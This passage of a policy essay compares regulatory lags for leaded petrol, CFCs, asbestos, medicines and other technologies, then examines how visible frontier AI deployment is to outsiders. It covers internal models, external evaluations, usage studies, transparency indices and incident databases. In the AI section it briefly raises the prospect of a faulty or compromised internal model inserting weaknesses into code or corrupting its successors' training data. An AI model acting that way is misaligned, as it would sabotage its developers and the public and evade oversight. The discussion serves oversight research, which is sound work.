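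For the next four decades, most American research on the question came from Robert Kehoe, a doctor who was also Ethyl's medical adviser. The lead, car and chemical industries paid for his laboratory. He found lead in people who lived far from traffic, concluded that it was natural in the human body and argued that it did no harm below a certain level. This was the mistaken threshold that Genus and Stirling describe. Everyone Kehoe could compare had already absorbed lead, so an ordinary level looked safe.

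The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, who was measuring lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth and kept finding contamination from the air. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. He and his colleagues later found sharp increases in lead in recent layers of Greenland's ice. The ice gave them the unpolluted baseline that Kehoe had lacked. The American Petroleum Institute, which had funded some of Patterson's earlier work, stopped funding him.

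The Environmental Protection Agency issued limits on lead in petrol in 1973, nearly half a century after the worker deaths. It also required filling stations to offer unleaded petrol from 1974, largely because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were about to fit to reduce smog. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely in step with the fall in the use of leaded petrol. That made it much harder to dispute where the lead came from, and in 1985 the agency ordered a cut of about 90% in the lead content of leaded petrol. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, though many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

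### Why CFCs took 13 years

Midgley also helped invent chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which became common in refrigerators and spray cans. They seemed extremely safe because they were stable and did not burn or poison anyone. But in June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the same stability lets CFCs last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can then destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

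Like lead in the blood, the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer was invisible, and manufacturers disputed it. Yet the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The treaty initially required industrialised countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century, and a 1990 amendment required a full phase-out.

CFC makers had much less control over the research. They funded studies, but universities and government agencies such as NASA did too, so the companies could dispute results but not decide which studies took place. The US National Academy of Sciences broadly supported Molina and Rowland's theory in 1976.

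Scientists could also compare independent measurements. In the early 1970s James Lovelock, a British scientist who had invented a very sensitive detector, found CFCs in air far from any factory. The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at one Antarctic station since the 1950s, and in 1985 its scientists reported that springtime ozone there had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. NASA's satellite had also recorded the fall, but its software had flagged the low readings as probable errors. The ozone hole frightened the public, but researchers had not yet proved its cause when countries signed the treaty. The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, wrote that the talks left the hole aside for that reason.

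Refiners had alternatives to lead, although substitutes are often cited as the decisive difference between the lead and CFC cases. Midgley knew in the 1920s that ethanol prevented knocking, but anyone could make ethanol, while Ethyl's owners held patents on leaded fuel. Existing CFC manufacturers, by contrast, expected to sell the replacements themselves. DuPont, the largest, cut back its work on replacements in the early 1980s, when new rules looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. Later that year it supported international limits, which would stop competitors from undercutting costlier products with cheap CFCs. The prospect of rules therefore helped produce substitutes, which made stricter rules easier to accept. Historians disagree about how much DuPont's change of mind owed to profit and how much to the science.

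### Asbestos and other late responses

Asbestos shows that a long delay is possible even when the early evidence comes from a government's own staff.

| Harm | Early warning | First lasting rule | End of most use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in Britain | 1898 | 1931, on factory dust | 1999 |
| Lead in American petrol | 1924 | 1973 | 1996 |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1978, on American spray cans | 1996 in rich countries, 2010 elsewhere |

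In 1898, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears decades after exposure, so people were still falling ill long after the dust had been controlled. *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001), a study for the European Environment Agency, describes such cases as "pipelines" of harm that nobody can stop after exposure. It includes CFCs as an example, because ozone loss will cause thousands of extra skin cancers despite the treaty restricting these chemicals.

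Harremoës and colleagues studied 14 hazards, from radiation to overfishing. In most of them, people delayed action because they were wrongly certain that there was no harm. But the researchers conclude that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information.

Cases chosen because the warnings proved right cannot show how often warnings are wrong. For the agency's second volume, in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms and judged that only four really were false. They drew those cases from published complaints about overregulation, so the result is not a general error rate for warnings, but it suggests that critics had overstated the number of false alarms.

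### Why hidden harm lasts longer

Hidden use of a technology can become public in a day because some people already know about it. Clearview had a list of its users, and He Jiankui's colleagues knew about the pregnancy, so a journalist needed only a document or a person willing to talk. A company's undisclosed use of an AI model can be exposed in the same way. The outcome then depends on whether a law already applies and whether the effects can be undone, as they can when a regulator orders a company to delete photographs but not when a child has been born.

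A harm may be hidden because nobody knows about it yet, not because someone is concealing it. In 1926 nobody had measured what leaded petrol would do to a generation of children, and a full list of the motorists who bought it would not have revealed the harm. Meanwhile, people came to depend on the product, and its apparently clean record became an argument for selling more. To find the damage, researchers needed instruments, years of measurements and funding that did not depend on what they found.

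Hidden use of a technology can also hide its harm. If police do not tell a defendant that a face search led to the arrest, the defendant's lawyer cannot challenge the match, and nobody can count how often such matches are wrong. According to Biometric Update, a judge ordered the disclosure of Clearview's role in an arrest in Washington, D.C., in July 2026, more than six years after the exposé.

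## Was it visibility and gradual spread that produced rules, or something else?

China made it a crime to implant gene-edited embryos little more than two years after a secret experiment became public. The United States took 49 years from the first workers' deaths to set a lasting limit on leaded petrol, even though it was sold openly.

In the table below, the lag runs from an early public sign of the problem to the first lasting rule with some force. Short-lived measures, such as New York City's 1924 ban on leaded petrol, don't count. The speeds for leaded petrol, CFCs and asbestos are rough judgements.

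| Case | Time to wide use | Visibility of use | Visibility of harm | What triggered action | First lasting rule | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric wiring, New York | Decades | High | High | Fires that insurers paid for | 1881 (insurers' standard) | Under 1, from the fires of 1881 |
| Car design, United States | Decades | High | High for deaths, low for the role of design | A book and a corporate scandal | 1966 | About 15, from crash research in the early 1950s |
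| IVF, Britain | Decades | High | No clear harm, but moral objections | A birth, then public unease | 1990 | 12, from the first birth |
| Third-party cookies, Europe | Years | Low | Low | Engineers' warnings and press reports | 2002 | 6, from a 1996 newspaper article |
| Phones in class, United States | Years | High | High | Worry about distraction and mental health | 2023 (Florida) | 16, from the first iPhone |
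| Teenage vaping, United States | Years | Low without surveys | High once surveyed | A national survey | 2019 (minimum age) | Under 2, from the 2018 survey |
| Clearview's face search, United States | Years | Hidden | Low | A newspaper exposé | 2022 (settlement under a 2008 law) | 2, from the exposé |
| Gene-edited babies, China | One experiment | Hidden | Low | A news report | 2021 | 2, from the report |
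| Recombinant DNA, United States | A few laboratories | High among scientists | None known | Scientists' open letters | 1976 (NIH-funded laboratories) | 2, from the 1974 letter |
| Leaded petrol, United States | Years | High | High for workers, low for the public | Smog control and independent research | 1973 | 49, from the deaths of 1924 |
| CFCs, United States | Decades | High | Low | Independent research | 1978 (spray cans) | 4, from the 1974 warning |
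| Asbestos, Britain | Decades | High | Low | A government study of workers | 1931 (factory dust) | 33, from an inspector's 1898 report |

### Slow spread and early rules

If gradual spread matters, we would expect societies to regulate technologies that spread more slowly at lower levels of adoption. A fixed delay before regulation would produce this pattern. Suppose a legislature always acts ten years after adoption reaches 1%. If adoption follows a logistic curve with a speed parameter of 0.3, the legislature acts when 17% of people have adopted the technology. With a speed parameter of 1, it acts when more than 99% have.

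The delay varies too much in the real cases to fit this pattern. Insurers wrote wiring rules when almost no homes had electricity, but Congress regulated car design when about four in five households owned a car. The delay varies just as widely for fast technologies. Congress passed Section 230 when fewer than a fifth of Americans were online, while states passed their current laws on phones in class after most teenagers had a phone.

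Cars got speed limits in 1901 but federal design standards only in 1966. The Australian state of Victoria passed an IVF law four years after its first IVF birth, while Britain took 12 years. The speed of spread cannot explain such differences. A technology that spreads slowly gives legislators more time to act before most people depend on it, but they still need a reason to act.

### Traceable harm and the wait for action

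If visibility matters, rules should follow soon after people can trace a harm to its source. Electrical fires and teenage vaping fit this pattern. Phones in class, cookies and asbestos do not, because teachers, engineers and a factory inspector recognised those problems years or decades before a lasting rule. In two cases, rules came before scientists had established the harm. The United States banned most CFC spray cans seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole, and the rules on recombinant DNA were meant to prevent accidents that never happened.

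Medicines provide a much larger sample, and most rich countries already have agencies with the power to withdraw them. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers products withdrawn over six decades. The median time from the first published report of a side effect to the first withdrawal in any country was six years, or three years for medicines launched after 1960. When a side effect was reported sooner after launch, the time from report to withdrawal was no shorter.

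Some of this delay was reasonable. In 71% of cases the best evidence before withdrawal was case reports, which can record coincidences. Regulators also have to consider what patients would lose. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* lists an extreme example, phenobarbital, a sedative also used to treat epilepsy, as withdrawn in Sweden 56 years after the first reported death. Onakpoya's sample leaves out every medicine that stayed on the market, so it cannot show how often a warning leads to action.

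Warnings come sooner when a harm is easier to trace to its cause. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* finds that the first report of heart damage came a median of 5.5 years after launch, compared with 15 years for the first report of drug abuse. Together, the drug studies suggest that visibility brings earlier warnings but does much less to speed up the response.

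### Focusing events

Disasters might explain why a long-ignored warning suddenly leads to a law. *After Disaster*, by the political scientist Birkland, develops the best-known theory of how this happens by comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defines a "focusing event" as one that is sudden, rare and harmful, and that officials and the public learn about at around the same time, so officials cannot easily keep it off the agenda. The event gives people who already wanted a new policy a vivid example and a larger audience, while those who benefit from the existing policy try to play it down or blame something else.

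The theory predicts that similar disasters will have different results depending on the politics around them. Birkland finds that outrage over the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over a spill cleanup law. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results, because its effects were hard to see and nuclear politics were already polarised.

The American drug law of 1938 is another case in which a disaster helped an existing proposal pass. The bill had been stuck in Congress for about four years when a company sold a children's medicine in 1937 dissolved in a poisonous liquid it hadn't tested. According to the FDA, more than 100 people died, and the public outcry pushed the bill through. Congress also changed the bill's drug provisions in response, and the final law required companies to get approval before selling new drugs.

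*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls such stories a "tragedy narrative" and describes the link between crises and new laws as a commonplace among scholars. But such stories are found by starting with a law that passed and looking back for a disaster. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (2021), Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues started with the disasters instead, comparing the number and severity of natural disasters in 85 countries between 2007 and 2011 with later changes in those countries' policies for reducing disaster risk. Countries with more frequent or severe disasters than usual did not improve their policies more, and if anything improved them slightly less.

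That is strong evidence against the idea that disasters generally produce reform, but weaker evidence against Birkland's theory. Birkland would expect a disaster to matter when a country has a proposal ready and a group pushing for it, and the study did not measure whether these conditions were met. The study also covered only eight years and relied on governments to score their own progress from 1 to 5.

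The theory of focusing events can also explain too much. Only a few cases in the table began with an accident, but if a book, a birth, a survey and a newspaper article all count, nearly every rule followed a focusing event. The theory is useful only if it can also identify events that will not lead to rules, such as the millionth American road death in 1951.

### Authority, insurers and organised groups

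In five of the six cases with lags of four years or less, somebody already had the means to act. Fire insurers could refuse cover, the FDA had authority over e-cigarettes, Illinois had a law on faceprints, the NIH controlled research grants, and federal agencies could restrict spray cans. In four of the six slower cases, nobody had comparable power when the problem emerged. For example, there was no federal environmental regulator to deal with lead in petrol until 1970.

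This is the clearest pattern in the table, though it comes from sorting a dozen cases whose outcomes are already known. It also has exceptions. British factory inspectors and American head teachers had some authority, but lasting rules still took decades for asbestos and years for classroom phones.

Medicines provide some further support. Onakpoya and colleagues found that African countries withdrew significantly fewer of these products than countries on other continents, although doctors everywhere could read the same published warnings. They cite World Health Organization figures showing that 39% of African countries lacked adequate capacity to regulate drugs. But some of the products may never have been sold there, which would also reduce withdrawals.

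Insurers explain fewer of the rules, since they acted on wiring but did little about car design. Organised victims played a small part in most of these cases, often because they did not know what had hurt them. Groups acting on others' behalf mattered more. Women's organisations campaigned for the 1938 drug law throughout its five years in Congress, and doctors' groups sued the FDA over its delay on e-cigarettes.

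### Resistance and substitutes

Congress quickly protected children's data, but third-party cookies went unchecked for years, partly because advertising networks resisted. Both problems arose on the fast-growing internet within a few years of each other, so the speed of spread doesn't explain the difference well.

The sequel to Harremoës and colleagues' study lists "slow and sometimes obstructive behaviour by businesses" as a common theme of its nine histories of late action on health hazards. But companies do not always need to hide evidence. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes fisheries research by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argue that when nobody knows how many fish a fleet can safely catch, political pressure leads officials to choose an optimistic estimate.

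Adoption also matters indirectly, because it affects resistance to rules. As a technology spreads, more people have something to lose, and slow spread can ease this part of Collingridge's dilemma. But a small, well-organised industry can resist effectively even when few people use its product, so adoption is only a rough guide to how hard a rule will be to pass.

Substitutes make rules easier to accept, but regulators can sometimes act without them. In the late 1970s American officials considered banning nitrites, which preserve cured meat but can form substances that cause cancer. No single substitute did everything nitrites did, including preventing botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. As Hansen and Tickner describe in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, the agriculture department compromised in 1978 by requiring bacon producers to use less nitrite and add vitamin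 C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of detectable levels of the cancer-causing substances.

The prospect of regulation encouraged DuPont to resume work on CFC substitutes. The availability of substitutes was therefore partly a result of regulation, which makes it hard to treat as a separate cause.

### Premature and needless rules

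A quick response is useful only if the danger is real. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu appeared among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, but the epidemic never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of the syndrome, including six deaths.

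One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. That decision would have been corrigible in Collingridge's sense, but some officials thought distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill. Hansen and Tickner think the choice to vaccinate was defensible given what scientists knew at the time.

Swine flu is one of only four genuine false alarms the study found among 88 alleged ones. The others were a 1977 warning label on the sweetener saccharin, official reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. A case counted only if regulators had acted and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the suspected risk did not exist. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. The evidence on another third was still unsettled, and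 most of the rest either never led to a rule or involved some other risk.

The count of four is a minimum because some cases are unsettled. If all of those proved harmless and had led to rules, the total would be about 33. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the study for classifying uncertain risks as real. For example, the earlier version treated an assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that feared dioxin risks were real. His objection is serious because it applies to the one-third of cases that seemed most secure.

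Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, but neither set of cases is a representative sample. Their 88 alleged false alarms came mostly from critics of regulation, and the European Environment Agency's editors and advisers chose the missed warnings.

A rule can also be excessive when the risk is real. Viscusi (2006) judges rules by their cost per life saved and finds that it is often inordinately high. Visibility may contribute by drawing attention to dramatic dangers instead of large ones. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites an estimate that pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in 2010, while the radiation released at Three Mile Island is projected to kill no one.

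### Why the cases cannot settle the question

Famous cases are over-represented in any comparison like this one. If 100 technologies each gave an early, visible warning and regulators quietly dealt with 80 of them, historians would mostly write about the other 20, and their readers would conclude that visible warnings rarely work. Geddes shows that this problem arises in practice in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. She retested the arguments of three well-known political studies on cases chosen without regard to their outcomes, and each time reached different conclusions from the original.

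The lag also depends on the starting date. Britain's IVF law came 21 years after Edwards published his work on fertilising human eggs, 12 years after the first birth and six years after the Warnock report. Each date is reasonable for a different question. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* identifies the date of the first credible scientific warning, but a warning is much easier to recognise as credible after it has proved correct.

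A rule does not prove that a society has adapted well. Section 230 did not require websites to remove posts they knew were defamatory, and Congress soon banned the device that kept 1974 cars from starting until people buckled up. People can also adapt without a law, as they did when they began silencing their phones in cinemas.

We can't compare the United States with a second one in which cars spread in five years instead of fifty. Comparing technologies from different periods is a poor substitute, because recent ones spread faster but also face more regulators, surveys and existing laws. The lag before regulation was short for vaping and long for asbestos, but that may reflect a century of new institutions more than any difference between the products.

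### How to build a better test

A better test would choose its cases before looking at their outcomes, as Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) did in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*. They combined hundreds of published lists into 2,878 distinct risks, drew 100 at random, and scored how strictly Europe and the United States regulated each risk in each year from 1970 to 2004. On average, they found no significant difference between the two, although people had confidently claimed from prominent cases that one was more cautious than the other.

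A study of technologies could use the same method. Researchers would record how quickly each technology spread, when outsiders could first trace its harm, which agencies had authority and how well organised its opponents and defenders were. They could then estimate the chance that a technology without a rule gets its first one in a given year:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(β₁S + β₂V + β₃A + β₄R)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline rate of new rules t years after launch. S is the speed of spread, V is whether people can yet trace the harm, A is whether an agency has authority, and R is the strength of organised resistance. Each β measures how strongly its factor affects the rate. If β₃ were 0.7, for example, having an agency with authority would roughly double the rate at which first rules appear. The data would include technologies that never got a rule, so the estimates would not rest only on cases where laws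 passed.

Researchers should measure the harm as well as record the date of the rule, and have people who do not know the outcome judge when the harm became traceable. They could also compare places that differed in only one respect. A historian of electricity, for example, might compare fire losses in cities where insurers inspected buildings with losses in similar cities where insurers did not.

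Such a study would take a lot of labour. For Hammitt and colleagues, one full-time researcher and six part-time assistants took about a year to build the list of risks, and two full-time researchers took another year to categorise and score them. Their list also contains only risks that somebody had already written about. To test the effect of visibility fully, researchers would need to include harms that nobody noticed at the time. Ice cores and stored blood samples can reveal some of these later, but only if scientists know what to look for.

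## How observable is the deployment of frontier AI?

Much of the evidence that later researchers will want about AI is already on the servers of the companies that build it. Outsiders can see some of this evidence, but they can see more of it for some questions than for others.

| Question | Main sources | Who controls them | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models exist? | Announcements, product launches, leaks | Developers | Models that only staff use |
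| What can they do? | Developers' own tests, outside tests | Developers, who decide when outsiders get access | The newest models, and abilities nobody chose to test |
| How do people use them? | Company usage reports, surveys | Developers; academics and pollsters | Many business accounts, AI built into other products, developers' own use |
| What harm results? | News stories, incident databases, company abuse reports | Journalists, database editors, developers | Harm that is thinly spread or that nobody connects to AI |

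### Models that only staff can use

Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI model inside the company, before or without public release. One ordinary reason for it is that engineers need weeks to train a new model to refuse harmful requests and to make it cheaper to run, as the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* explains. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) adds that a model which speeds up AI research is worth more to a company if its competitors don't have it.

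When a company releases a model publicly, many outsiders inspect it for free. Customers complain, journalists try awkward questions, academics run tests and hobbyists post ways around the safeguards. A model used only inside the company gets none of this scrutiny, because its users are employees, who normally owe the company confidentiality.

Models deployed only inside a company can still affect the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as "upstream" of public products, because companies use their best models to build the next ones. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that a faulty or compromised model could insert weaknesses into code or corrupt the training data of its successors. Customers might then encounter the problem years later and be unable to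 trace it to a model they had never heard of.

Outsiders sometimes learn about internal models by accident. In July 2025, a US government employee leaked access to at least 52 internal language models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to AI Frontiers. Some developers give outsiders no model to inspect. Safe Superintelligence, founded by a co-founder of OpenAI, has never released one.

Governments can also have difficulty keeping track of frontier AI. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two named models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, points out that the order did not cover the models' successors, and cites reports that Anthropic finished training a successor later that month. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June.

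Outsiders can know that a model exists without knowing what its developer does with it. Charnock and colleagues therefore count a model as internally deployed if it does sensitive work inside the developer, such as writing training code, even if the public can use it too. Anyone can test a public model, but only the developer knows how much of its own research the model does unsupervised.

### How far ahead are unreleased models?

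The America First Policy Institute says undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026, but doesn't explain how the lead was measured. The closest published estimate is of a different gap, how far into the future an outsider would have to see to be as well informed as an AI company employee. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, guessed 2.5 months, which was close to the median answer from the company staff he had asked.

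That figure covers everything useful an employee learns, including how companies train models and handle safety problems. But Shlegeris thinks staff no longer learn about new capabilities much earlier than outsiders do, because competition pushes companies to release models soon after testing them. The delay used to be longer. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the work behind o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months.

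A second informal estimate suggests that internal models have a longer lead over public ones. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay about the start of April 2026, includes a guess that the best public models can complete software tasks that take people a bit over an hour, with 80% reliability. For the best internal models, the guess is a bit under two hours. If those times are 65 and 110 minutes, and task length doubles every seven months, the lead is a little over five months. If it doubles every four months, the lead is three months.

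Claude Mythos Preview allows a more direct comparison, because Anthropic published its test results in April 2026 without releasing the model to the public. A commenter on the same essay read scores off a chart in Anthropic's documentation that uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Mythos Preview scored about 161.0, and Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time, scored about 152.6.

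The length of that 8.4-point gap in months depends on the pace of progress. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, the frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026. At that rate, the gap is eight months. But Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, equates an 8-point gap with four months in 2026, when progress was faster. The gap is also between models from one company, so the lead over the best public model from any company may have been smaller.

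Epoch AI's four-month figure is for a different gap, the one between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. Both kinds are available to the public, so this gap shows how quickly a capability spreads among developers rather than how long it stays hidden.

A typical lead of two months is therefore plausible for early 2026, but individual models can be much further ahead. Companies could settle the question easily, because they know when their staff began using each model, when customers got it and how it scored on the same tests.

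### Mathematical results from unreleased models

Outsiders can sometimes see what a model can do before they can use it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published that August, reports that the company found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented many more results from an internal frontier model that the company was still working to release.

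Each proof showed the public that OpenAI had a model with at least the mathematical ability needed to produce it. Mathematicians could check the argument themselves rather than trust the company. OpenAI also provided versions that a computer can check for many of the October results.

A list of successes gives little information about how often a model fails. A model that solves ten problems out of twenty is far more reliable at mathematics than one that solves ten out of ten thousand, but the published list looks the same. The August release was a "selection" of ten results. In October OpenAI also published figures on how many problems the model had attempted, summaries of its reasoning for ten results, and estimates of the computing power it used. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, which suggests that the ability would not be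 especially expensive to use once the model was on sale.

Mathematical ability is unusually easy for outsiders to observe, because publishing a model's proof harms nobody and makes the company look good. The best evidence that a model can break into computers would be a working attack, which no responsible company would post online. Outsiders are therefore likely to hear first about the abilities that a company is proud of and can safely show.

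### Tests by outsiders

To learn about a model's dangerous abilities, the public depends on evaluators with special access, who often get little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. A week is enough for basic prompting and finding obvious weaknesses. Longer access gives more assurance, but it takes up staff time, may delay the launch and may mean testing a version that differs from the one customers get.

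Tests before release can also come too late to cover internal use. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies whether outside safety tests took place before broad internal deployment. One company said they did, one said only some did, and one said they took place afterwards. One company had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment.

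The most thorough outside review so far took place between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared unpublished information about how staff used and monitored AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

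But any of the four could have left the pilot without the public finding out, and each could remove or anonymise its own unpublished information. METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing information mattered a great deal to its conclusions. It admits that its need for good relations with companies affected some judgements, including how hard it pushed back on removals. These terms made it easier for companies to take part, but they also prevent readers from knowing whether a fifth company joined and then dropped out.

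Documents about internal models go out of date quickly too. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that its conclusions do not apply to the more capable Mythos Preview.

Academics without special access are further behind. *Frontier Lag* finds that the median paper tested models about 10 points below the public frontier at the time, which is roughly ten months of progress at the average pace. A doctor who reads a new study of AI diagnosis may therefore learn about a model that most users have already replaced.

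### Company usage reports and surveys

The best-known company studies draw on very large numbers of conversations, but each covers only some of the company's customers.

| Study | Sample | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) | About 1.1 million chats from personal accounts | Business and education accounts, users who said they were under 18, people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their chats |
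| Anthropic, first Economic Index report (2025) | More than 4 million chats from free and Pro accounts | Business accounts, and software that connects directly to the model |
| Microsoft, *Working with AI* (2025) | 200,000 American chats with Bing Copilot | The Copilot built into Word, Excel and other office software |

Each sample also reflects the company's own customers rather than AI users in general. Computing and mathematical tasks made up about 37% of the conversations in Anthropic's report, while only about 4% of the ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's report were about programming. The categories differ somewhat, but most of the gap is probably because programmers favoured Claude.

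Leaving out some kinds of use can change a study's conclusions. About 70% of the ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work by mid-2025, but the study excluded accounts that employers pay for. A reader of Anthropic's first report would have concluded that people mostly worked alongside AI. That report left out use through the company's API, which connects the model to other software. When Anthropic added API use in September 2025, it found that users handed a whole task to the model in 77% of that use, compared with about half of ordinary chats.

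Surveys cover users of every AI brand and are independent of the AI companies, but they rely on people knowing and remembering when they used AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab warns that respondents may not count AI built into other products, such as autocomplete. And when an AI agent runs unattended on a company's server, there is no user to survey. AI companies' own usage reports are hard to check because the chats are private and outsiders usually can't see how the company classified them.

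The use of open-weight models is even harder to track. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can study the conversations, but someone who downloads a model can run it without the developer having any record of its use.

The public knows least about how developers use their own models. Charnock and colleagues quote a few statements, such as Anthropic's that Mythos was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Anthropic has also reported that staff using Mythos Preview became four times as productive on average. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI had made engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI only about 1.6 times as fast shortly before then. The essay argues that people overstate the benefit when they imagine doing all their current work by hand, because they would never have attempted some of it without AI. Outsiders lack the data to determine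 which estimate is right. They also have no regular figures on how long internal models work without supervision or how many of their changes a person reviews.

### What the transparency scores measure

Two regular reviews are meant to grade how much companies disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University, gives a company one point for each of 100 items it discloses, such as where its training data came from. The index grades openness, not safety, so a company could earn a point by disclosing a poor practice.

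*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models and how those models affect society.

Changes in method partly explain the fall in the average score from 58 to 40. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new items, set a higher standard for several old ones and scored four of its 13 companies for the first time. The four new companies alone are unlikely to explain the fall, because they would have had to score about zero to bring the average down to 40 if the other nine had still averaged 58. Stricter marking could explain much more of it, though probably not all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. The index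 is good evidence that companies disclose less than half of what its designers consider useful, but weaker evidence of how much openness declined in a year.

The second review, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), covers only what companies publish about the effects of models already in use. The nonprofit, whose members include AI companies, assessed 13 organisations by reviewing more than 150 documents. It found that the leading organisations had made significant progress in sharing usage information, but only moderate progress in reporting incidents and violations of their rules. Other organisations had made limited progress in reporting incidents.

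Partnership on AI concludes that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. The increase in information is compatible with the falling Stanford scores, because a company can publish a detailed study of its users while disclosing less about how it trained the model.

### Incidents that reach a database

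Most public lists of AI harms start from news reports. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that opened in 2020, and its editors decide whether an AI system was plausibly involved in harm or a near miss. The OECD runs a similar monitor that uses software to find and group news stories from around the world.

Lists of AI incidents work well for events with a victim, a date and an identifiable system. In a typical case, police jailed a Tennessee grandmother after a mistaken face match. The lists show engineers and regulators which kinds of failure have happened, but not how often. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023, according to Stanford's AI Index. The rise could come from more harm, wider use of AI or more interest from journalists. Even a perfect count of incidents would have to be divided by the amount of use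 to give a rate, as road deaths are divided by miles driven.

Harm spread thinly across many people is rarely reported as an incident. Suppose employers use an AI system to screen two million job applications, and it wrongly rejects one more applicant in every 200 than a human recruiter would. Ten thousand people would lose an interview, but none would have anything unusual to tell a reporter, because each would have received an ordinary rejection. Unlike patients who fall ill after taking a medicine, who usually know what they took, these applicants may not know that software read their applications.

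Other harms have an obvious victim but no visible link to AI. A man who loses his savings to a fraudulent email can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it, and the police will record a fraud either way. If a model wrote it, the developer might find the conversation that produced the email, but only if it hosts the model and searches its logs.

Companies publish some of what they find. According to Partnership on AI, they report sexual images of children that users generate or upload, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. American law requires online services to report sexual images of children when they discover them, which helps explain why regular figures exist for this category. Companies also voluntarily report some security incidents, but they often overlook broader harms to users and society.

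### What is becoming easier or harder to see

Repeated surveys and larger company studies have made public use of AI much more visible since 2024. Harm from AI is only slightly more visible, because the databases that track it collect more cases but still depend on someone noticing that AI was involved.

A few evaluators and officials now know more about frontier models than they used to, and Partnership on AI finds that companies increasingly share information privately. The public's knowledge has improved less. *Frontier Lag* finds that the gap between academic tests and the public frontier has been growing by about four points a year. Companies also now release some models only to selected customers. The America First Policy Institute describes Fable as a version of Mythos with reduced abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and AI research, so members of the public who test Fable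 learn least about Mythos in the areas where it could do the most damage.

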